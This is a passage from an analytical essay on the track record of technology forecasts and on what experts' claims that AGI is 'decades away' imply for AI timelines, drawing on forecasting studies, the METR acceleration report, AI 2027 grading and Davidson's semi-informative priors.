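In Fye and colleagues' study, the success rate was about the same for forecasts of up to five years and of six to ten years, then fell to 14% for longer ones. Mullins found no such decline. The forecasts she assessed succeeded 34% of the time at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that. The forecasts Kott and Perconti assessed did well at twenty years or more.

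The 30% rule may hide a real decline in accuracy, because it allows a larger error for longer forecasts. It counts a ten-year forecast as right if the event falls within a six-year window, and a thirty-year forecast as right if the event falls within an eighteen-year window. If the typical error grew in proportion to the forecast's length, from three years to nine, the success rate would stay the same. The larger error would still matter to a government deciding when to prepare.

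The fall to 14% is harder to dismiss because it happened despite the more generous allowance. Mullins covered populations and natural resources as well as technology, but the technology forecasts in her sample also succeeded 37% of the time, so the mixture of subjects doesn't explain the difference. The two teams used different documents, and neither sample represents forecasts in general.

### The dispute over the futurists

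Holden Karnofsky, who was then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. The economist Tyler Cowen wanted to know how good past thinkers had been at predicting the future, without picking those who are famous for being right. Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, describes how he asked the consultancy Arb Research to score three writers famous for their science fiction: Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Clarke. Arb searched about a third of their nonfiction and left out their stories. For predictions at least thirty years ahead, it got these results:

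| Writer | All predictions | About what technology could do | Rated difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 44% of 52 | 73% of 15 | 48% of 21 |
| Clarke | 47% of 277 | 51% of 167 | 58% of 24 |
| Heinlein | 32% of 60 | 41% of 34 | 6% of 17 |

In 1964, Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 people would use telephone screens to study documents and read books, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. But he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is impressive, Heinlein's bad and Clarke's somewhere in between. Summarizing Arb's report in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) says that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

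The percentages leave out predictions that Arb found ambiguous or nearly right. If those count as wrong, the overall figures fall to 35% for Asimov, 40% for Clarke and 28% for Heinlein. The scorers also knew the outcomes when they rated each prediction's difficulty, so hindsight bias may have made the correct ones look easier than they were. Karnofsky admits he has no benchmark for a good score and that another reader could judge the same predictions differently.

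Dan Luu, a software engineer, checked the predictions of futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known ones. The three he could score were right 3%, 7% and 10% of the time. Many of the others were too vague to judge or were predicting things still too far in the future. He thinks futurists usually fail because they apply one big idea to everything, understand their subjects superficially and don't study their past mistakes. For contrast, he looked at people with better records, including the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right, and executives at Microsoft in the 1990s. He attributes their success to deep knowledge of their field, which seems to contradict Wise. But he chose these people from memory because they had done well, and he warns that this may have biased the comparison.

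Estimates of the futurist Ray Kurzweil's accuracy vary widely depending on the scoring. An admiring article put it at 86%, but when Luu checked the list of predictions the article cited, he got 7%. Karnofsky cites two other studies of predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. About as many of his predictions for 2009 were true as false, but for 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. His predictions were therefore less accurate further into the future, and most of the failures came from expecting too much too soon. In 2001, for example, he thought that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year every year. Luu points out that the actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years per year.

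Karnofsky and Luu disagree less than they seem to, partly because they looked at different people. Luu scored futurists from Wikipedia's list, who may owe their fame to bold predictions, while Karnofsky relied on Arb's scores for three writers who became famous for something else. Karnofsky's claim is also modest. He accepts that past forecasters were overconfident, but thinks that thoughtful people have often been right about 40–50% of interesting predictions, which is enough to take such predictions seriously. Luu's results are a good reason to doubt any futurist who is certain, but they don't show that nobody can foresee anything.

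### Starting from inventions

The research group AI Impacts, whose collection Kokotajlo proposed as a fairer sample of inventions, looked for sudden jumps in technical performance. Its researchers gathered suggestions and compared each advance with the earlier trend in some measurable quantity, such as the range of a weapon or the length of a bridge. They counted an advance as a discontinuity if it achieved at once what would have taken at least ten years at the previous rate. They found ten that were clearly equal to more than a hundred years of progress at that rate on at least one measure, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic.

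The rule's main advantage over a list of famous mistakes is that it doesn't depend on what anybody said beforehand. For the same reason, the study can't show how often experts were surprised. To learn that, somebody would have to find out what informed people expected before each jump. A jump in performance may have been planned for years, as Sputnik was, and an invention that advanced gradually may have astonished people who weren't following it. Even with that information, the sample would contain only things that were built, so it couldn't show how often experts correctly predicted that something would not be built.

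### What a decisive study would have to do

In 2019, Muehlhauser investigated how accurate long-range forecasts are. His main finding was that we can learn very little from old ones. He thought the studies by Albright, Fye, Kott and their colleagues all suffered from many of the same weaknesses.

Many forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, forecasters predicted that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. If wide access means thousands of people, early computer networks may qualify, but if it means billions, the forecast was wrong. Other forecasts are precise but hard to check. A 1980 forecast said that 400 cities would have more than a million inhabitants by 2000, but Mullins's team found figures only for other years. Mullins could verify only 57% of the forecasts she considered clear enough to assess, and nobody knows whether the rest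 were more or less accurate.

Old forecasters also rarely stated probabilities, and researchers seldom have a baseline that shows how hard the forecasts were. Without one, a perfect score could come from easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion for ten years. Mullins calculated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time and concluded that every method did better, but Muehlhauser did not find her baseline convincing. Her conclusion also goes beyond her evidence, because she tested only whether each method did significantly *worse* than guessing. The expert forecasts succeeded slightly less often than the guesses would have, although the difference could be due to chance.

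Muehlhauser adds that the forecasters had little reason to try hard, since hardly anyone planned to check their answers. Most studies also can't show why some forecasts did better than others. The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided many of these problems in his work on political forecasts. He gave experts precise questions with a fixed set of answers, so he could compare their accuracy with random guessing. But when he published his results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had reached their end dates.

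A better study of technology forecasts would begin with a rule for choosing statements, such as every forecast about an unbuilt technology in certain journals over certain years. The rule would have to cover dismissals as well as promises. The researchers would also need a separate list of important inventions, chosen without regard to surprise, to find those that nobody had forecast. Before looking up any outcome, they would decide what each statement meant and what would make it wrong. They would record an overdue technology as "not yet" instead of dropping it from the average, and compare the experts' forecasts with those from a simple method, such as extending the existing trend.

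To test Yudkowsky's claim that "decades away" carries little information, the study would also have to follow the same technologies over time. Japan's government has run Delphi surveys since 1971, asking experts when particular developments will arrive. The experts answer the same questions in several rounds and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds. Where a topic appears in several surveys, researchers could check whether the expected wait shrank as the years passed.

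The sample of inventions can be small if the effect is as strong as Yudkowsky suggests. Suppose experts call a technology "decades away" in either 30% or 90% of the cases where it is less than five years off. To find out which, researchers could pick ten such inventions fairly and conclude that the rate is 90% if experts had said it about at least seven of them. If the cases were independent, this test would give the wrong answer only about 1% of the time, whichever rate was true. Detecting smaller differences would take many more cases. Researchers would also need to know how often experts say "decades away" about technologies that are in fact decades away.

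## Whether artificial general intelligence resembles these cases

Even a perfect study of old inventions would be informative about AGI only to the extent that AGI resembles them. The resemblance depends mostly on whether progress has to cross a sharp threshold, how much of the progress outsiders can see, whether people agree on what would count as success, and whether a basic discovery is still needed.

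### Is there a threshold to cross?

Fermi's reactor began to behave differently once its multiplication factor passed 1. AI, by contrast, has mostly improved in visible steps, with each new model scoring somewhat higher on public tests than the last. If that continues until AGI, outsiders can follow its approach much as Chanute followed the falling weight of engines.

There might still be a threshold, because AI may speed up the research that produces better AI. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of old AI forecasts, quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1959 that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. A simple version of the condition looks like this:

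time for the next generation = time for this one × (increase in difficulty ÷ increase in research speed)

Suppose this generation of AI took 12 months to build and makes research 1.25 times as fast. If the next generation is 1.4 times as hard to build, it will take over 13 months, and progress will slow down. If it is only 1.1 times as hard, it will take about ten and a half months, and the one after that about nine. As in Fermi's pile, a small difference decides whether the process dies away or keeps accelerating. But each round takes months instead of a fraction of a second, and nobody can measure the speedup or the difficulty as accurately as Fermi could count neutrons.

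METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, has made the best attempt so far to measure how much AI speeds up AI development. It spent eleven weeks investigating research inside Anthropic, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises its report of 5 November 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with wide uncertainty. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, human researchers still control the work and use AI mainly as an assistant.

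These findings suggest that the feedback has begun, but a very useful new tool would also produce a single doubling of speed. To show that progress will keep accelerating, METR would need to find that each round is faster than the last. METR also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

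### How much can outsiders see?

In 2020, Aird argued in *Failures in technology forecasting?* that the bomb was a poor guide to AI because armies had developed it in secret from early on. AI research was led by civilian laboratories such as DeepMind and OpenAI and was, he wrote, if anything "worryingly open". Kokotajlo replied that OpenAI had already started to become less open, and that what matters is how open the research is when the most dramatic advances begin. He thought it would probably be closed by then, so only insiders would have advance warning unless there were leaks or spies, or progress was slow enough for outsiders to extrapolate. Aird accepted that the comparison with the bomb would become more relevant if research closed, but only from then on.

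Kokotajlo's prediction has held up well. By October 2026, Anthropic had finished training three models since July that it had not released. These models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace, though someone who looked only at the public models could argue that, as thezvi says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post about the METR report.

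METR saw the internal data, but it says Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, cut most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the report. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted "We redacted a lot" in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. Szilard asked Fermi to keep quiet about graphite for a similar reason.

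The laboratories are still far more open than the wartime bomb project. They sell their models, publish test results and announce their goals, including OpenAI's aim of building an AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic voluntarily gave METR access. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI published figures on how its models' basic training had improved over time and called on other companies to do the same.

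I think the Soviet satellite programme is a closer comparison than the atomic bomb. Anyone who reads the news knows what AI companies are trying to build and roughly when they hope to finish, but outsiders can't tell how far along they are. Companies that need customers and investors probably couldn't keep this work out of the news for years, as wartime governments did with their uranium work.

### Would people agree that it had arrived?

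People could check whether Sputnik was in orbit and whether Fermi's reactor sustained a chain reaction, but AGI has no such test. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026) reports a comment by Henry Papadatos, who directs the French nonprofit SaferAI, that the term made sense when AI systems could only play games such as chess and Go, but means less now that they are already fairly general. To write a question about AGI that somebody could settle, the Forecasting Research Institute asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed.

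Flight was less clear-cut than the reactor. The Wrights' 59 seconds in the air satisfied one definition of flying in 1903, but the practical long-distance machine Newcomb had in mind came years later. AI systems may likewise meet the weaker definitions of AGI long before the stronger ones. That would make a single overnight surprise less likely, but people could also easily go on denying that anything important had happened.

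Forecasters can avoid some of this vagueness by choosing narrower events. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, defines the arrival of an "Automated Coder" as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Outsiders might have trouble telling when a company reached this point, but its managers would probably know. Such an event could arrive as suddenly as the reactor did, regardless of what people then called AGI.

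### Is a discovery missing?

Before December 1938, physicists could not have built a uranium reactor however much money they had, because nobody knew about fission. By 1954, building a satellite was mainly an engineering problem. People who expect AGI soon think it, too, is now mainly an engineering problem, while many sceptics think it still requires a discovery as basic as fission.

The sceptics' position has a long history. In 1977 John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, said that the field needed "conceptual breakthroughs", and that he would want "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first. He guessed it would take between five and 500 years. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a different kind of computer, in which large groups of components share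 each task. Today's neural networks work roughly this way, though they run on ordinary digital chips, so researchers have since found at least one of the missing ideas.

METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next twelve months. This favours the comparison with satellites, but METR said it wasn't confident in the conclusion and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic removed the analysis of obstacles from the public version. Even a good investigator can miss a gap in knowledge, as Szilard did when he patented a chain reaction without knowing that nuclei could split.

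If AGI requires a discovery that nobody has made yet, it could arrive soon after somebody makes it, as Fermi's reactor ran four years after the discovery of fission. An expert who is sure that something is missing therefore has good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, but much less reason to say how many decades it will take.

### Where forecasters expected too little of AI

Some forecasts about AI itself can now be checked. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran a forecasting tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on AI or other dangers, and others were *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the 172 questions. The organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers, so nobody could have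 picked them for being surprising.

AI did better than expected on all four of the AI tests in the results:

| What AI did | Probability given by experts | Probability given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
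| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The four results were correlated because language models improved faster than expected, which raised every score at once. This is closer to one large surprise than to four. The chance of all four happening would be only about 1 in 32,000 if the results were independent and the superforecasters' probabilities were right.

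The same forecasters expected too much of green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about a thirtieth of what the superforecasters expected and a sixtieth of what the experts expected. They weren't pessimistic about technology in general, so their record doesn't support a rule that inventions come sooner than people think.

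Experts underestimated AI progress again in a later survey. In late 2025 the institute asked its panel about the hardest section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

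A reader pointed out that the section had only 15 problems, so 14% means about two correct answers and 33% means five. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three. The experts were still badly wrong, because they expected in five years what happened within months, but their error amounts to about three problems.

### Where forecasters expected too much

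In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. The scenario was somewhat faster than their median forecasts at the time. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the scenario's first months with what happened and finds that the measurable quantities advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July 2026, the pace was nearer 75%.

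The average hides large differences:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (a coding test), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The overall score also depends on how the measures are combined. The 65% figure is an average by category, a method chosen because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75%. The score for a single measure can also vary widely with the forecast used for comparison. For the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, progress was at 104% of the pace in the forecasting model behind the scenario, but at 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error.

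They also scored badly on how much AI was speeding up AI research, partly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. In a reply on Second Thoughts, a blog that had criticised the scoring, one of them explained that this change lowered the score more than any slow growth since then. So part of the shortfall comes from correcting an old measurement.

By January 2026 the team expected fully autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, after the METR report, AI Futures Project announced in the title of an update that the "intelligence explosion" would probably happen in 2027 after all. It calculated that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up AI research five months ahead of the scenario.

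thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that Kokotajlo had given such an acceleration only about a 4% chance. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his median date for an AI that could take over all AI research from about 2030 to 2027. The blogger himself puts the chance of this in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks that anyone who changed their mind so much in November should have done it months earlier, since the companies had been saying the same thing.

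*AI 2027* therefore looked too fast in February and, by one measure, too slow in November. The new estimate is based on one company and on evidence the public can't check, so it doesn't overturn the earlier grade. But it suggests that a year or two is too short to judge whether a forecast of AI progress is too fast or too slow.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus have also moved their dates in both directions. Wesney (2026), in *Futures of Intelligence*, gives their date for "weakly general AI" as February 2028. About five months later, in late July 2026, Metaculus showed August 2028, a delay of six months. Over the same period, the date for a more demanding kind of general AI moved nine months closer, from July 2033 to October 2032. These are changes of opinion, not errors measured against outcomes. The weaker question also depends on a short list of specific tests that companies may have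 little reason to attempt.

### Why a surprising test score isn't a surprise about AGI

In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Some of his colleagues thought a machine able to play great chess would have reached the core of human intelligence. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. It could do almost nothing else, so its win was not the sign of general intelligence that some people had expected.

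Newer tests are broader, but the difficulty remains. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group that made the programming forecast gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. In late November 2026, thezvi reported that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of them, the Riemann Hypothesis. If the proof stands, it came fourteen years before the panel's deadline. Yet in the same post, thezvi also called AI "remarkably bad" at writing, which an AGI would also have to do well.

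People who agree about tests can also disagree widely about AGI. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters' median was 2028, two years before the experts', but their median date for AGI was 2047. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* (2026) says that a different group, who answered a survey about AI in 2025, were about right on test scores, and their median date for machines better than people at every cognitive task was 2030. These respondents may be unrepresentative, since Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the survey as tracking something like the worldview of *AI 2027*.

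Short-term accuracy doesn't yet tell us whose long-term forecasts to trust. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, and experts gave 9%, but nobody can score those forecasts until he says so or 2030 arrives.

An unexpectedly high test score should still change our minds somewhat. Suppose such a score has a 60% chance of appearing if AGI is ten years away and a 40% chance if it is fifty years away. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise a 20% belief in the nearer date to about 27%. Several independent surprises would raise it much more, but test scores tend to rise together, so several high scores are weaker evidence than the same number of independent surprises.

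### Early promises and the optimism of insiders

AI has also had failed predictions like Bhabha's about fusion. In 1962 Good guessed that machines would cause an explosion of scientific progress by 1978, and in 1967 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence. But writers often exaggerate this record. Minsky denied making the most famous prediction, printed in *Life* magazine in 1970, that a machine would match an average person within three to eight years. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27% expected adult human-level machines within twenty years, and 42% thought they would take more than fifty. Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed such machines as a medium-term possibility.

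AI forecasters may also lean towards optimism because of who enters the field. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to become AI researchers, and more likely still to work on AGI. This would make their forecasts too early on average, even if they reasoned well from everything they learned afterwards. In a collection of published predictions, the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. Most of the predictions AI Impacts had found came from these two groups.

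Some of that gap may come from the experts' knowledge. AI Impacts says it can't separate the two explanations, and that wishful thinking could produce the same pattern. In the 2022 tournament, the experts gave an average probability of 24.6% to the AI results that later occurred, while the superforecasters gave 9.7%. Whatever drew the experts into their field, they were too pessimistic about those tests, though less so than the superforecasters. That doesn't show that their dates for AGI are any better.

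The same doubt applies to the heads of AI companies. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of their panel's forecasts fall far short of these leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The leaders have seen models that the panel hasn't, but people who expected AGI in 2080 probably would not have started a company to build it. Comparing the leaders only with the Wright brothers is misleading because we know only in hindsight that the Wrights would succeed. A fairer comparison would include everyone who set out to build a flying machine, such as the members of a French society for heavier-than-air flight founded in 1863, forty years before anyone flew one.

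## What a story of surprise can establish about AI timelines

Szilard tried to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction in the same month that chemists in Berlin discovered fission. He made the request in a dated letter, so the story doesn't depend on memory or a reporter's wording. One sound case like this refutes the claim that the people closest to a technology would certainly know if it were near.

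A story of surprise refutes only the certainty that experts' dismissals are right. Someone who thinks they are right 99.9% of the time expects about one in a thousand to be wrong, so hearing about Szilard gives that person little reason to revise the estimate.

Stories like this also can't show how often experts are wrong or in which direction, because they leave out the correct dismissals and the broken promises. The closest evidence is Kokotajlo's minimum of 2%, which covers only inventions that people eventually built, and the counts by Fye and Mullins, which showed no general bias in either direction among events that had happened.

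### How much "decades away" should lower the odds

Yudkowsky's strongest claim is that experts say "decades away" almost regardless of how far away a technology is. An example with invented numbers shows what would follow if he were right.

Suppose that before you ask any expert, you give AGI a 10% chance of arriving within five years. Then you ask one, who says it is decades away. To see how much this should change your mind, imagine 1,000 technologies in the same position, of which 100 are less than five years off and 900 are further away:

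| | If Yudkowsky is roughly right | If experts can usually tell |
|---|---|---|
| Expert says "decades away" about the 900 far ones | 720 times (80%) | 720 times (80%) |
| Expert says "decades away" about the 100 near ones | 60 times (60%) | 8 times (8%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| Chance of arrival within five years, after "decades away" | 60 in 780, or 7.7% | 8 in 728, or 1.1% |
| Chance of arrival within five years, after any other answer | 40 in 220, or 18% | 92 in 272, or 34% |

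The same two words lower the chance slightly in one column and almost to zero in the other. Two people who start from the same 10% and hear the same expert could end up with chances that differ by a factor of seven, only because they disagree about the ratio.

Surprise stories prove that the number in the row about near technologies isn't zero, but they can't show whether it is 60 or 8.

That row matters most. If experts say "decades away" about 60% of near technologies, the chance of early arrival falls only from 10% to about 6% as the rate for far technologies rises from 60% to 100%. A fair sample of important inventions, with a record of what experts said just before each one, would therefore settle much of the dispute.

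Asking more experts helps only if they have different reasons for their answers. If ten experts each gave independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 0.75, the combined ratio would be about 0.06 (0.75¹⁰), which would lower the 10% to about 0.6%. But if all ten say "decades away" because none of them can see how to build the technology, their answers together provide little more evidence than one would. Similarly, the editors who ignored the Wright brothers made each other's silence look like independent evidence.

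An expert's reasons can also be more informative than the date they predict. The AI researcher who answered Yudkowsky in the comments on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* admitted that she gave contradictory timelines when pressed, so her dates were nearly worthless by her own account. But she also reported that new research papers disappointed her about as often as they impressed her. She didn't think that would happen if secret projects were far ahead of published work, unless their researchers were unusually good at strategy. Her observation was therefore evidence against a hidden AGI in 2017.

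### Waiting for a one

A ratio close to 1, like the one in Yudkowsky's column, does not necessarily mean that experts are incompetent. A player waiting to roll a 1 on a twenty-sided die always expects to need twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. Scott, the reader who proposed this example, wrote that there was "nothing wrong with this picture".

The player can be compared with Wilbur Wright if the die has fifty sides and the player rolls it once a year. Before every roll, the correct forecast is an average wait of fifty years. A forecast picked at random has about a 4% chance (1 − 0.98²) of being followed by a 1 within two years. But people who tell surprise stories start from the 1 and look back two years, and the forecast they find there is always "fifty years".

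When rolling a die, the average wait for a 1 is longer than the wait for an even chance of seeing one, because a few waits are very long. Another reader calculated that someone rolling the twenty-sided die is more likely than not to have seen a 1 after 14 rolls, though the average wait is 20. An expert who says "fifty years" may mean the average wait or the wait for an even chance. For the fifty-sided die, where the average is fifty years, an even chance comes after only about 35.

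The die also offers another explanation for the joke about fusion. If the chance stays constant, the expected date moves one year later every year, without anyone making a mistake. But a long run of failures should make people doubt their estimate of the number of sides. If somebody had rolled a thirty-sided die every year since Bhabha's speech in 1955, the chance of never having rolled a 1 would be about 9%. That could be bad luck, but a die with many more sides would explain it better.

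One reader objected to the comparison because people can study AI and influence how it develops, which they can't do with a die. Others replied that Scott was describing uncertainty, not recommending that people sit and wait. One pointed out that he led a research team at MIRI, which works on the dangers of AI. The objection still matters because researchers usually learn as they work, while the player learns nothing between rolls.

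Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, explains that a model based on repeated attempts suits a project whose difficulty is deeply uncertain and which has no close precedents to suggest how long it will take. The model is of little use when people can measure what fraction of the work they have done and how fast they are going, as with the number of transistors on a chip. It also works badly for something that would have obvious forerunners, such as a large civilisation on Mars, although it might help to forecast when the forerunners will appear.

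By this test, the search for a nuclear chain reaction was like the die until 1938, because nobody knew that fission existed and another year of failure gave little hint of how close success was. By 1942 it was no longer like the die, because Fermi could watch his multiplication factor approach 1. Sputnik's builders could also see what remained to be done. AGI falls somewhere between these cases. Anyone can watch test scores rise, but people disagree about which score, if any, would mean the work was nearly finished.

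Many technologies also need several successes in sequence. Davidson tried a model of this, in which the chance of finishing in a given year starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades, its annual chances were within a factor of two of the simpler model's, because Davidson didn't assume how many steps were left.

### What remains after discounting the experts

If Yudkowsky is completely right, the ratio is 1 and the 10% chance stays at 10%. The expert's words would raise the chance only if experts said "decades away" more often when a technology is near than when it is far, and none of the three views includes that claim.

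So a person who stops listening to pessimistic experts has no new reason to expect AGI soon. They return to their *prior*, the probability they gave before considering the experts' opinions, and they need other evidence to set it. The 10% in the example was invented. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay said he had once spread about 95% of his belief almost evenly over the next century and kept 5% for later. This gives any five-year period a little under 5%, but he didn't say why he chose a century.

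In his report, Davidson tries to base the prior on history. He asks what it would be reasonable to believe if you had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and had since learned only how much effort went into it and that nobody had built AGI. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as any person, at no greater cost.

He begins with a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace: if something has failed *n* times and never succeeded, its chance of succeeding next time is 1 in (*n* + 2). After 64 years without AGI, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the following year and about a 20% chance between 2021 and 2036. But it would also have given AGI a 50% chance in its first year and 91% in its first ten, which nobody should have believed about such an ambitious project.

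Davidson's solution is to start from a lower chance. If the chance in the first year was 1 in *N*, his preferred version of the rule gives:

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (*N* + years of failure so far)

With *N* = 300, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 364. The chance of failing every year until the end of 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 ≈ 95.8%

which leaves about 4.2% for success. Almost everything depends on *N*, because with *N* = 100 the result is about 9% and with *N* = 1,000 it is about 1.5%.

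To choose *N*, Davidson looked at four reference classes:

| Reference class | Suggested chance in the first year | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300, optimistic 1 in 50 | Most |
| High-impact technologies that such fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 | Weakly |
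| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | Least |

For the most informative class, Davidson listed 11 scientific and technical successes, which took a median of 75 years. He admits that the list suffers from selection bias because it includes only efforts that succeeded. The surprise stories have the same problem, but Davidson tries to correct for it. His cautious estimate is that a field has only a 25% chance of success in its first hundred years.

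He uses the class of technologies under development in 2020 as a check. If scientists were pursuing ten technologies that could transform society, and his method implied that several would arrive every decade, it would overestimate their chances. He expects fewer than one such arrival in twenty years, so he caps the first-year chance accordingly. For the class of developments that transformed society, he assumes only two in history. The data on mathematical conjectures are the best of the four, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building an AGI.

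He settled on 1 in 300, within a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He then measured effort by researchers' work or by computing power instead of years. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain more attempts, and the 4% rose to 8% or 15%. After combining these versions and allowing a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, he put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 8%, with a range from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%.

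One of his results weakens the argument that AGI must be far off because people have failed to build it since the 1950s. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, 64 years of failure lower the annual chance only to 1 in 364. Someone who had always expected the project to take centuries shouldn't be much surprised by a few decades without success. The same failure should lower the estimate more for someone who was confident that AGI would be easy. Putting the chance of AGI by 2036 far below 5% requires having thought it extremely hard before anyone tried to build it.

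Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report, warns that the choice of reference classes greatly affects the result. A commenter on the LessWrong copy called the method "useless", arguing that there was no clear first attempt at AGI to which anyone could give a sensible probability. Davidson concedes that the idea of separate attempts isn't literally true, and he calls all his arguments about the first-year chance fairly weak. The commenter is right that the 8% is not a measurement, but the calculation makes people state how hard they initially thought AGI was, which they can otherwise leave vague.

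The figures are also out of date. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. The method deliberately ignores what AI systems can do, so the lower figure would be a reasonable starting point only for someone who knew nothing about their abilities. In 2021 he thought this omission made the near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. It could now make them too low, because AI has passed so many tests sooner than forecasters expected.

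### From a chance to a precaution

People can disagree about all these probabilities and still agree on what to do. In the simplest case, preparing is worthwhile if:

chance of early arrival × loss if unprepared × share of the loss that preparation prevents > cost of preparing

In the opening example, preparing cost 1 unit and would prevent the entire loss of 50, so the threshold was 2%. The 7.7% in Yudkowsky's column is well above this and the 1.1% in the other column is below it, so whether people should prepare depends on how informative they think experts are. If the loss is 200, the threshold falls to 0.5%, and people should prepare whichever column is right.

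Ord's conclusion in *The Precipice* works in the second way, since it depends only on very high stakes and a non-negligible chance. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody has enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world, "but we don't need to wait for certainty". *Monday AI Radar 18* reports that his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. If the remaining 20% is split evenly between the two ends, he gives about a 10% chance that AI will begin to transform the world within three years.

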